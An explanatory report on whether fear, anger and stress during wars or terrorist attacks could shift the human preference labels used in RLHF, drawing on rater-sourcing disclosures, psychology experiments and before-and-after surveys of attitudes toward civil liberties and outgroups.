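# How crisis and perceived threat could distort the human preference data used to align AI

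## How human preference data are collected and where a crisis can enter

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers a person judged better. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude collect them late in training, once a model can write fluently, and use them to train it to give answers people like and avoid answers they object to. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person who supplies the judgments is a rater, and each recorded judgment is a label.

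Raters follow the news, and some live where a crisis is happening. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied whether perceived threat, a person's belief that they or their group are in danger, makes people harsher toward wrongdoers and warier of outsiders. If it does, labels collected during a war or a wave of terrorism could train those attitudes into a model that stays in use after the danger has passed. No public study has yet shown this in a deployed model.

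### From comparisons to a trained model

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides the standard method into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example prompts with suitable answers. Second, raters compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use their labels to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, higher for answers that people would tend to prefer. Third, the language model being trained (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started.

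Developers ask for comparisons because many questions have no answer key and because judging is easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert points out that people can reliably pick the better of two poems long before they could write it.

The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

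$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. For a difference of 1, the formula gives about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of 100 comparisons. If their scores were equal, A should win about 50. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result as 2 and 1. During training, the developers start with the labels and look for scores that fit them. If A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted difference is close to 1.

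Lambert lists many influences on that one number, including the answer's honesty, tone and length, the rater's psychology and culture, and the interface on the screen. The formula doesn't separate the rater's opinion of an answer from the effects of what the rater has just been through.

Some developers do without the reward model. Direct preference optimization, the best-known method of this kind, uses a mathematical fact about the last training stage. If that stage worked perfectly, the policy would give each answer its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Here $r$ is the answer's score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. One can therefore work backward from the probabilities to the scores:

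$$r_A - r_B = \lambda\left(\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability for an answer and $\pi_0$ the starting model's. (The rescaling factor is the same for both answers and cancels.) Developers put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the policy itself until the formula fits the labels. The method needs the same labels as before, so a tilt in them can reach the policy by either route.

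### Who supplies the judgments

Companies say little about their paid raters, and the best descriptions come from open datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the raters. Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers, on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely.

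The big chat models depend on similar arrangements. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, mentions workers from "data work platforms" who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". According to AFP reporter Daxia Rojas's 2025 article, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Scale AI's clients include OpenAI and Microsoft, Anthropic works with Surge AI, and GlobalLogic has supplied workers for Google's Gemini. Most data workers are freelancers or have short contracts. Their pay ranges from about one US cent per task on one Scale AI subsidiary to $30–50 an hour for experts on another. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires at least $16 an hour.

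According to Lambert, a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000 and delivers the labels in several batches, and buyers throw away much of the early ones while the two sides work out what they want. Because the labels arrive in batches, a crisis lasting a few weeks could cover one whole batch and miss the next. The buyer and vendor also agree on detailed instructions for the raters, which outsiders normally don't see.

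Ordinary users supply feedback too. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists reports that users send through thumbs and feedback buttons. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks them to choose one. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) only presumes that these choices train a later reward model, but Lambert counts the same ChatGPT screen among the usual ways of collecting preference data.

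Models can also stand in for human raters. Two well-known open datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, took their labels from GPT-4, which tends to rate its own answers higher, as Wang and colleagues note. A model judge needs a standard, and companies increasingly write one down. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 21, 2026), a long account of the values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic has Claude use the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for training and evaluation.

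Members of the public occasionally get a say in such documents. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements mostly involved sexual or graphic material, critiques of conspiracy theories, and political content. OpenAI adopted some changes to the Spec and deferred or rejected others. It also acknowledged that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. A model's rankings could therefore reflect people's fear after an attack if it was trained on preferences they gave at that time.

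### Where the raters live

Little is public about the workers who produce data for the leading commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scorecard covering 13 companies, gives a point for disclosing what data workers earn, which countries are home to at least a quarter of them, and what protections they have. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored zero on this item (Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* and *OpenAI Transparency Report*), although Anthropic published a good deal about protections. The 13 companies averaged 31 percent across all the items on data acquisition.

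After interviewing workers from 30 countries, the sociologist Antonio Casilli told Rojas that most data labelers live in low-wage countries, although the business is growing in the United States and Europe. In Dublin, workers at Covalen, which provides Meta with services including AI training, went on strike in January 2026, according to the research group SOMO. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found content moderation operations in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. Some of these sites are probably near armed conflict, given how widely they are spread. But moderators screen posts, and nobody outside the companies knows how many also compare AI answers.

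Some people in or near a war have supplied preference labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 4.7 percent of the raters for coding tasks were listed under the country code PS, for Palestine, and 2.6 percent were in neighboring Jordan. Wang and colleagues report that rating began in August 2024, during the war in Gaza. The PS code covers the West Bank as well as Gaza, so these figures do not establish that anyone rated answers under bombardment. These raters were also judging computer programs, where a change in moral outlook is unlikely to show.

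The other cases are weaker. *MENLO* (2025) is a dataset of judgments about how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, including Ukrainian. Its vendor recruited people where the language is in common use "whenever possible", which suggests but does not confirm that it recruited in Ukraine. Several annotators for *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) lived in Syria, but they worked on a test of Arabic dialects rather than on preference labels.

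A crisis can reach raters who do not live in a war zone. A bombing in London or New York would frighten raters there, and many raters elsewhere would watch it on their phones.

### Four ways in for a crisis

In an invented example, a model writes two answers to the prompt "Should the police be able to hold terrorism suspects without trial?" Answer A gives the arguments for such detention but dwells on the innocent people who would be detained and on the need for a judge. Answer B defends such detention for as long as the danger lasts.

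In a calm month 73 of 100 raters prefer A, and the fitted gap in score is about 1. Then a bomb goes off in a railway station. The same 100 people see the same two answers again, and now only 60 prefer A. The gap drops to about 0.4. Answer A still wins, with less than half its former lead, and the only thing that has changed is the raters' judgment. (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a related effect, in which the strain of the rating work itself shifts the labels.)

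A crisis can also change the data when raters judge as they did before, because users ask different questions. Before the attack, a few people a day asked about detention in general terms. Afterward, thousands ask whether the three men arrested last night should go free before trial, and many mention the men's nationality. The reward model then learns from far more cases of this kind, worded by frightened people. The questions in a dataset may even date from one crisis and the labels from another, because prompts can be written well before they are rated. The prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference came from two collections of real chats that ended in April 2023 and April 2024, months before the raters saw them.

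A crisis can also change who does the rating. If the bombing closes the vendor's office and the work moves to a city where most people favored B all along, A's share falls although nobody has changed their mind. Rating work does move between places, usually for more ordinary reasons. Kenyan labelers say that Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, suddenly cut off their access in March 2024; Scale AI says it closed accounts for breaking its rules. Emergencies also bring people into the work. One Spanish labeler who spoke to Rojas started during the coronavirus pandemic. A change of vendor alone might alter the labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from Scale AI tended to give strong verdicts, while those from Translated tended to hedge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors' training of raters caused the difference, though they acknowledge that Translated's prompts may have been easier.

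A crisis can also affect the people who write the rules for raters. A nervous company might tell its raters to mark down any answer that could weaken public support for security measures. Raters would then follow that instruction even when they privately prefer the answer it penalizes. When a model judges answers using a written document, one edited paragraph could change every label it produces afterward. Companies expect to revise these documents. Anthropic calls its constitution a "living document", and OpenAI has a process for changing individual parts of the Model Spec. Most revisions are presumably improvements, but a rule added during a crisis could remain afterward if nobody reviews it.

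Someone who knew only that A's share had fallen from 73 to 60 percent could not tell which of these had happened, or in what combination. The remedies also differ, since bringing in new raters would not undo a rule change and restoring the old rules would not address a large influx of new questions.

### What "transient" and "parochial" would mean

People who worry about crisis-era labels tend to assume that the shift is transient and that it is parochial. Both are claims to test.

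A shift is transient if raters return to their earlier judgments of the same answers once the danger has passed. It is parochial if they give more weight to their own group, and less to outsiders, than they did in calm times. A simple way to test for parochialism is to vary who the suspects are in the detention prompt. Raters who come to accept detention without trial for foreigners, but not for fellow citizens under the same suspicion, have become more parochial. If they come to accept it for everybody, they have become more severe or less attached to trials, which may be just as worrying but is a different change.

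Either claim could turn out false. People can learn something true from an attack about a danger they had dismissed, and they may keep the new view for good reasons. In that case, the older labels are out of date.

Direct evidence from AI preference data is missing on both points. No public study has given the same raters the same comparisons before, during and after a crisis. Existing datasets are a poor substitute. They usually contain prompts, answers and labels, often with timestamps, but their identifiers for individual raters are unreliable and they usually lack direct measures of what a rater was going through, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe. OpenAI's public-input exercise was a single round, and the company acknowledged that its methods do not capture shifts over time. Labels on questions of value also vary in ordinary times, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position*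 (2026), so a change between two dates may have nothing to do with a crisis. For now, the evidence that threat changes judgment has to come from laboratory volunteers, survey respondents and judges passing sentence, none of whom were rating AI answers.

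## What fear and anger do to moral judgment in experiments

Experimenters can randomly assign people to be frightened or angered, which nobody collecting labels in a real crisis can do. If the two groups then judge the same case differently, the emotion (or whatever provoked it) is the likely cause. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades, with very uneven results. The better experiments suggest that "threat" is too coarse a word for what people feel after a bombing, because some are mostly frightened, others are mostly angry, and the two groups judge differently.

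### Fear, anger and September 11

Fear usually comes with a sense that something bad may happen and that one can do little about it. Anger comes with a sense that one knows who did wrong and that something can be done about it. According to appraisal-tendency theory, these beliefs outlast the event that caused them and shape the next judgment, so a frightened person keeps expecting harm and grows cautious, while an angry person keeps looking for someone to blame and is readier to hit back.

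*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) tested the theory on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (Carpenter, 2003) describes the procedure. A few weeks after the attacks, the researchers measured participants' fear and anger. About two months after the attacks, they tried to strengthen one emotion or the other in the same people by asking them to describe what about the attacks made them most afraid, or most angry, and then showing them news articles and images chosen to deepen that feeling.

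People prompted to feel fear gave higher estimates of risk and planned more precautions than people prompted to feel anger. They were also more pessimistic about dangers unrelated to terrorism. Angry people thought that further attacks were easier to prevent and that they themselves were safer. Anger raised support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, while fear raised support for a more conciliatory foreign policy, even after the researchers controlled for participants' politics. People who already felt more fear or anger showed the same pattern, so the news clips alone can't explain it.

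Hardly anyone in the sample was calm, probably. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20 percent, and the average American's at 48 percent. Angry people were less pessimistic than frightened people but may still have been far more pessimistic than they were before the September 11 attacks. Because the experiment only compares the two emotions, it can't show how far either group had moved from its peacetime judgments.

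Unlike the volunteers in Lerner's earlier laboratory studies, people in the national sample had strong feelings about the questions and knew a lot about the subject, as she explains in an account reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008). She therefore didn't know whether briefly inducing an emotion would still make a difference. It did, which matters here because raters also start with opinions about terrorism and war.

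The effect also depends on which negative emotion people feel. In a national field experiment on the same attacks, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that angry people offered more causes for the attacks than sad people did (*Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*).

More recent work also points to anger. In *An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven "Shifts to the Right"*, Eadeh and Lambert asked why reminders of Islamist terrorism make conservative positions more attractive, which earlier researchers had attributed to fear. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes their three experiments. In one, participants rated a politician who favored either a military or a diplomatic approach to terrorism. In another, they read about terrorism as a question of justice or of security, or about something unrelated. In the third, they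 wrote about what made them angry or fearful about terrorism, or about something unrelated. Anger was the main emotion behind the conservative shifts in all three experiments, and the shifts were narrow.

A developer who watched only the average could easily miss all this. Suppose that, after the railway station bombing in the earlier example, 10 of the 73 raters who preferred the answer defending trials become angry and switch to the other one, while 10 of the other 27 become frightened of what an unchecked police force might do and switch the opposite way. In this invented example, a fifth of the raters have changed their minds, but the share who prefer the answer defending trials is still 73 percent and the fitted gap in score is the same.

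### Anger at one offender, punishment for another

Most prompts raters see have nothing to do with terrorism, so a crisis would affect preference data much more if anger at the attackers also made raters harsher toward a careless driver or a dishonest salesman.

*Sober Second Thought* (Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock, 1998) tested whether anger from one event carries over to judgments about unrelated people. Participants watched either a film clip chosen to make them angry or a neutral one. Then, in what they believed was a separate study, they judged people who had caused harm. Some participants were anonymous, and others expected to have to justify their judgments. Among anonymous participants, anger from the film carried over to their judgments of the people in the second study. Accountable participants felt just as angry, but their anger had less influence on the punishments they chose.

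A year later, in *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) tested whether anger also stops affecting people's judgments once the original offender has been punished. They recruited 133 undergraduates and showed most of them a scene from the film *My Bodyguard* in which a man beats up a helpless teenager. Beforehand, they told 27 students that the man had been caught and punished and 29 that he had escaped punishment on a technicality. Another 50 heard nothing about what happened to him, and 27 did not see the film. Everyone then read four stories about carelessness or dishonesty. In one, a parking attendant leaves a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill, and it rolls down and injures someone. In another, a foreman keeps an assembly line running with a loose safety guard, and a worker loses two fingers. For each story, the students rated blame, recklessness, intent, damages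 and deserved punishment. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for punitiveness, or how severe a penalty a person thinks a wrong deserves.

The film made all three groups who saw it about equally angry. Among students who believed the man had escaped punishment, differences in anger accounted for 51 percent of the differences in punitiveness, compared with 3 percent among those who believed he had been punished and 1 percent or less in the remaining two groups. Students who believed he had escaped punishment also seemed to pay less attention to intent. In the other two film groups, students punished more when they thought the harm was intended. Among those who believed he had escaped punishment, that link was too weak to detect once the researchers took anger into account.

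The 51 percent figure comes from fewer than 30 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 20 and 75 percent. The researchers also assigned the film's ending at random, but not how angry each student felt. They found that the angrier members of one group were harsher than its calmer members, which doesn't show that the whole group became harsher. Alternatively, the students may simply have learned that offenders get away with things and adjusted their penalties. Goldberg and colleagues reject this explanation because no student reported seeing a connection between the film and the stories. That argument isn't decisive, since people are often unaware of what has influenced them.

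After a terrorist attack the planners are often still at large, and in a war the enemy's soldiers may never face a court. Those are the conditions in which anger carried over. If the result holds, raters would be most likely to bring their anger to unrelated prompts while the culprits were free, and an arrest or a trial might weaken the effect even if people stayed angry.

Accountability seems like a simple way to limit the effect of anger on raters' choices, and the short justifications that HelpSteer3-Preference raters wrote are already a mild form of it. How much they help probably depends on who the raters think will read them. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) sets out a model in which people who know their audience's views, and haven't yet committed themselves, take the easy course of adopting a position the audience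 will accept. Raters who have to explain a choice to an unknown reader may think harder about it, but those who know that the customer wants tough answers about security have a reason to supply them even when they aren't angry.

### Reminders of death

Terror management theory holds that people can live with the knowledge that they will die because their culture offers them a meaningful world and a valued place in it. In this theory, anyone who breaks the culture's rules weakens that protection, so people who have just been reminded of death should be harsher toward rule-breakers and more generous toward those who uphold the rules. A crisis fills the news with deaths, so if the theory is right, raters should hold more firmly to their own group's norms whether or not they feel particularly angry.

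In the best-known test, reported in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (1989), Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues recruited 22 municipal court judges from a large city in the American Southwest. The judges filled in questionnaires, which for half of them included questions about what would happen to them as they physically died and what emotions the thought aroused. All the judges then read a realistic case file on a woman accused of prostitution and set her bond, the sum she would have to put up to go free before trial. Judges who had written about death set an average of $455, while the others averaged $50. The two groups did not differ measurably in mood.

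The gap between the two groups' averages is roughly 0.9 standard deviations of the answers (a Cohen's d of 0.9), which is a very large effect for two questions in a packet of forms to have. But with about 11 judges in each group, the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to twice that size.

Rosenblatt and colleagues repeated the test with students whose attitudes to prostitution they had measured, keeping only the third who disapproved most and the third who disapproved least. Among the students who disapproved most, the death questions raised the average bond from $78 to $414. Among the others, it rose from $118 to $146, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, students who had thought about death recommended a larger reward for a woman who had helped the police catch a mugger. If these findings are sound, reminders of death push people further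 toward values they already hold, so raters with different values would move in different directions.

Hundreds of experiments followed, and most of the published ones supported the theory. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) was the most serious attempt to check it, with 21 American laboratories testing more than 2,200 people. It repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Some laboratories designed their own procedures, and others followed a protocol developed with advice from several of the original authors. Neither group found the effect. Across the project, the estimated difference was 0.07 on a scale much like Cohen's d, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17.

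Klein and colleagues concluded that the effect might still be real but doubted it was robust. They also suggested that reminders of death may strengthen loyalty only in certain political climates or around catastrophic events such as terrorist attacks. At least one of the original authors had warned them about the timing of their data collection, which ran from September 2016 to May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump.

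Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, objected in 2020 that the project's own plan required at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they kept only laboratories that met this standard, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalyzed the data under 45 defensible rules for deciding whom to include, and calculated for each rule whether the data better fitted an effect or no effect, and by how much. The data favored no effect under 43 of the rules. Under the other two, which kept less than half the data, they favored an effect by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7. The critics' preferred selections left between 225 and 699 people, too few for a clear answer. With nearly everyone included, the data favored no effect over a uniform positive effect by about ten to one.

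Other replications have also failed. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports several failures, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), a project covering 22 laboratories in 11 countries, confirmed one early step in the theory, that writing about one's death makes death-related words come to mind more readily. The project did not test whether it makes people judge others more harshly.

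Publication bias, the tendency for failed experiments to go unpublished, is probably much of the reason the older literature contains hundreds of positive results. In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. They concluded that some of the effects are probably real but that many may be spurious, and advised future researchers to assume a Cohen's d of about 0.37. Past studies averaged about 28 people per group. An experiment that small would miss a true effect of 0.37 about seven times in ten, so a complete record should contain many failures.

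Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) analyzes the same data and reaches a harsher conclusion. It estimates that about 11 percent of all the studies run, including unpublished ones, would have produced significant results. The plausible range starts at 5 percent, the rate expected from chance alone. One therefore can't rule out that all of the published successes are false positives, although 15 studies have results too strong for ordinary luck to explain. The two readings differ mainly on whether some of the effects are real, and neither shows which studies to trust.

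One refinement of the theory holds that death reminders strengthen whatever norm is on a person's mind. *Focus theory of normative conduct and terror management theory* describes an experiment in which people set bond for a prostitute. Those reminded of death were harsher after the researchers had drawn their attention to conservatism and security, and drawing attention to benevolence counteracted this. That would matter for rating work, because raters work all day with written guidelines that emphasize certain norms. But *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results of this kind and found an average effect of 0.34, which fell to somewhere between −0.36 and 0.15 after corrections for publication bias and flexible analysis.

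### Stress and moral dilemmas

A crisis also puts people under stress. Psychologists often test how stress affects moral judgment with sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway train so that it kills one worker instead of five. They call it utilitarian to accept the sacrifice and deontological to refuse it because killing is wrong. In "personal" dilemmas, the sacrifice requires harming someone directly, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the train.

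For a while, the results seemed to agree. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* summarizes experiments using the Trier Social Stress Test, in which volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. Youssef and colleagues found that stressed volunteers gave fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas. Li and colleagues also found more refusals. Using a method that separates two reasons for refusing, respect for the rule and a general reluctance to act, they found that stress strengthened both.

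The Trier test lasts minutes, far less time than a war, and findings on longer-lasting stress conflict. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*, found more deontological choices among Chinese students who reported more stress over the past month. Zou, Wu and Liu (2025), in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, reanalyzed the data on those 197 students. The association appeared when they reduced each answer to a yes or a no, but not when they used the full six-point scale. They then ran a new preregistered study of 208 people in China and found no reliable association by any of four methods. That sample was probably large enough to detect an association as strong as the original one, but could easily have missed one that was half as strong.

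Two other studies point in the opposite direction from the Trier experiments. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who felt more stressed were less sensitive to moral rules and more sensitive to consequences. *Changes in moral decision-making during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Enikolopov, Medvedeva and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of 311 people during the first months of the pandemic. The average number of utilitarian choices in personal dilemmas rose from 2.84 in March and April to 3.17 in May. Both studies are surveys, so something other than stress may explain the patterns.

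Even a consistent result would be weak evidence about parochial values, because the usual dilemma is about how many people die. A person can refuse to push a stranger off a footbridge without caring whether the stranger is a foreigner.

### From minutes of emotion to months of danger

The difference between fear and anger is the best basis for predicting how a crisis might affect raters. It was found in a large national sample, held for emotions people already had as well as induced ones, and fits Eadeh and Lambert's later experiments on anger. Frightened raters might come to prefer answers with more warnings and precautions, perhaps even on subjects unrelated to the crisis, like travel or health. Angry raters might prefer answers that name a culprit and recommend a firm response. Nobody has tested either prediction on AI answers. Most of the direct evidence on terrorism also comes from Americans,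 whereas rating teams can span dozens of countries.

Anger plausibly carries over to judgments of unrelated offenders, but this finding needs a much larger replication before anyone relies on it. The evidence on death reminders is too weak to support a prediction. Even if raters did become harsher after a bombing, that wouldn't show that reminders of death were the cause, because a bombing also brings anger, grief and new information about danger. The findings on stress are inconsistent even about the direction of the effect.

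A separate problem is how long the effects last. Experimenters usually ask for a judgment within minutes of the film clip or writing task. Rife and colleagues found that death-related thoughts had already weakened after people read a short news item about a hotel. If emotions faded that quickly, a rater who saw alarming headlines at breakfast would be back to normal within a few comparisons, so the headlines would hardly change a batch of labels.

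But a war renews the emotion every day. In the September 11 study, fear and anger were still associated with different judgments two months after the attacks, though no experiment had sustained them in the meantime. People also adapt. Zou and colleagues argue that people learn to cope with lasting strain, which could be why chronic stress seems to affect moral judgment less than a sudden scare does. Someone who has heard sirens for six months may feel little fear at the next one and still have become convinced, through loss or argument, that the other side deserves no mercy. A film clip can't reproduce that, but surveys that happened to be under way when an attack took place come closer because the respondents' fear is real.

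## How terrorist attacks change tolerance and support for civil liberties

Terrorist attacks sometimes happen while a survey is under way, so some people answer in the days before the attack and others in the days after. Political scientists compare the two groups to see how opinion shifts when the fear and anger are real. Opinion usually shifts modestly, mostly on subjects closely related to the attack. Whether it shifts to the political right depends partly on who the attackers were.

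### What the surveys measure

Political tolerance is the willingness to let groups one dislikes keep their ordinary rights. Researchers often measure it by asking people to name a group they dislike, then whether its members should be free to hold a rally or teach in a school. General questions about free speech are less useful because nearly everyone favors it. In *A Climate of Threat and Vulnerability*, the introduction to a book on American opinion after September 11, Davis argues that commitment to rights is best studied where they conflict with something else people value. For example, a person who supports protection against unreasonable searches may feel differently when it protects a suspected terrorist.

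Most research on terrorism measures attitudes related to parochialism, not parochialism itself. Some surveys ask how people feel about Muslims, or whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. Others ask whether the police should be able to read private messages or hold suspects without charge. One of these attitudes can change without the others, and support for letting the police read everybody's messages is not in itself parochial.

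A terrorist attack in the middle of a survey creates a natural experiment, in which researchers estimate the effect of an event they did not control. Attackers do not plan around the interview schedule, so chance should largely determine who answers before the attack and who answers after. If the two groups' answers differ, the attack is the likely reason.

Comparing people interviewed before and after an attack shows its effect only if the second group had heard about the attack and was otherwise much like the first, and if nothing else that could have changed their answers happened in the same few days. Researchers compare the two groups' ages, education and past votes, and they often rerun the analysis on a date when nothing happened to check that no effect appears. Even if these conditions hold, the two groups are made up of different people, so the comparison shows how far the average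 moved but not how many individuals changed their minds.

### How far opinion moves

The broadest summary of this research is Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes* (2022), a meta-analysis that pools 1,733 estimates from 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. Godefroidt converted each estimate to a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. On average, terrorism had a correlation of 0.126 with hostility to outgroups, 0.131 with conservative positions, and 0.090 with rallying around the nation and its leaders.

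These effects are small. Godefroidt illustrates them with a scale on which Americans rate their feelings toward a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On average, terrorism would lower a neutral rating of 50 to about 43 for illegal immigrants and raise it to about 57 for the Republican Party.

Even 7 points is probably too high, because nearly half of the studies never compared people before and after an attack, or with and without a reminder of one. They asked respondents how worried they were about terrorism and what they thought of groups such as immigrants, then checked whether the answers were correlated. For hostility to outgroups, the average correlation is 0.167 in these studies, 0.090 in experiments, and 0.089 in natural experiments and studies that followed opinion over time. The first figure is probably higher because people who already distrust Muslims are readier to worry about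 Islamist terrorism, so some of it reflects attitudes that existed before any attack. Experiments and natural experiments have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the lower figure more credible. On the 100-point scale, a correlation of 0.09 amounts to about 5 points.

The shift also varies by subject. Hostility grew about twice as much toward Muslims and immigrants as toward other outgroups. Support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties was one of the most responsive conservative positions (correlation of 0.164), while a mixed category that included environmental policy hardly responded (0.004). If raters react like survey respondents, an attack should mainly affect labels on prompts about policing, surveillance and migration, and leave most of a typical dataset unchanged.

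Researchers later extended Godefroidt's dataset to March 2023, keeping only Islamist terrorism in Western democracies. The average effect across all the studies was a Cohen's d of 0.22. Famous attacks attract more studies, and once the researchers allowed for this, the average attack had an effect of 0.16, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.23. September 11 and the Paris attacks of November 2015 had effects above 0.20, while the effects of the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing and the 2015 Copenhagen shootings were roughly 0.05 to 0.10. For nearly half of the 15 attacks, the researchers could not rule out an effect of zero.

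That analysis mainly tested whether people in the West have become used to terrorism, as many commentators believe. Reported effects shrank by about 0.01 a year after 2001, but the early studies were mostly American, and American studies tend to find larger effects. When the researchers accounted for the country, the number of deaths and the study's design, the decline almost disappeared. The number of earlier attacks made little difference either.

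The same researchers then compared two attacks near London Bridge. In June 2017, three men with a van and knives killed eight people. In November 2019, one man with a knife killed two. Both attacks came during general election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that compared their opinions with the parties' positions. The researchers compared people who used the site in the one, two or three days before each attack with people who used it in the same number of days afterward. The effects, as Cohen's d, were as follows, with the ranges covering the different numbers of days:

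| Shift toward | 2017 attack | 2019 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tougher security policies | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Restricting immigration | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Feeling English | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Feeling British | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

The 2019 attack came after several others and killed fewer people, yet its effects were nearly as large. Opinions on income redistribution, state intervention in the economy and the environment did not move after either attack, which again suggests a narrow shift. (The questions on security and immigration differed somewhat between the two years, so small differences in those rows mean little.)

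Before the railway station bombing in the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters preferred the answer defending trials. As a rough estimate, if the raters' leanings follow a bell curve and the shift of 0.16 standard deviations seen in surveys carries over in full to rating, which nobody has tested, about 67 would still prefer that answer afterward. The fitted gap in score would fall from 1 to about 0.7. The example's drop to 60 would take an effect more than twice as large as the average attack produces.

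### Loyalty and equality after the 2005 London bombings

After an attack, people can change their minds about wiretaps because they have learned something about the danger. A change in their moral values would be more worrying, since raters apply those values to many kinds of prompts.

*Boosting Belligerence* (Van de Vyver, Houston and colleagues, 2016) compared two nationally representative surveys commissioned by the British government, with 2,031 respondents in all. Interviewers happened to carry them out about six weeks before and one month after July 7, 2005, when suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's Underground and a bus. The researchers interpreted the answers using moral foundations theory, which holds that people on the left judge right and wrong mostly by harm and fairness, while people on the right give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

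Among people on the left, agreement with the statement "I feel loyal to Britain despite any faults it may have" was 0.21 points higher after the bombings, on a five-point scale. Their agreement that all groups in Britain should have equality was 0.19 points lower, and they were more negative about Muslims and immigrants. The views of people on the right hardly differed between the two surveys. Left and right had differed measurably on loyalty and equality before the bombings, but the researchers detected no difference afterward.

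Respondents valued loyalty more and equality less, which is close to what one would expect if their values had become parochial. But their answers did not change on following rules, or on whether they wanted everyone to be treated justly, even people they did not know. If they had started to care less about outsiders in general, their answers about justice for strangers should have changed too, unless they were thinking only of strangers in Britain.

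One weakness of the study is that it measured each value with a single question, none of them from an established test of moral foundations. Van de Vyver and colleagues also acknowledge that the second survey may have missed a difference between left and right that still existed. To check, they used another survey that began in August 2005. In it, the left–right gap in attitudes to immigrants was back to its old size, though that comparison included only 289 people. The gap may have reopened quickly, or its earlier narrowing may have been partly due to chance.

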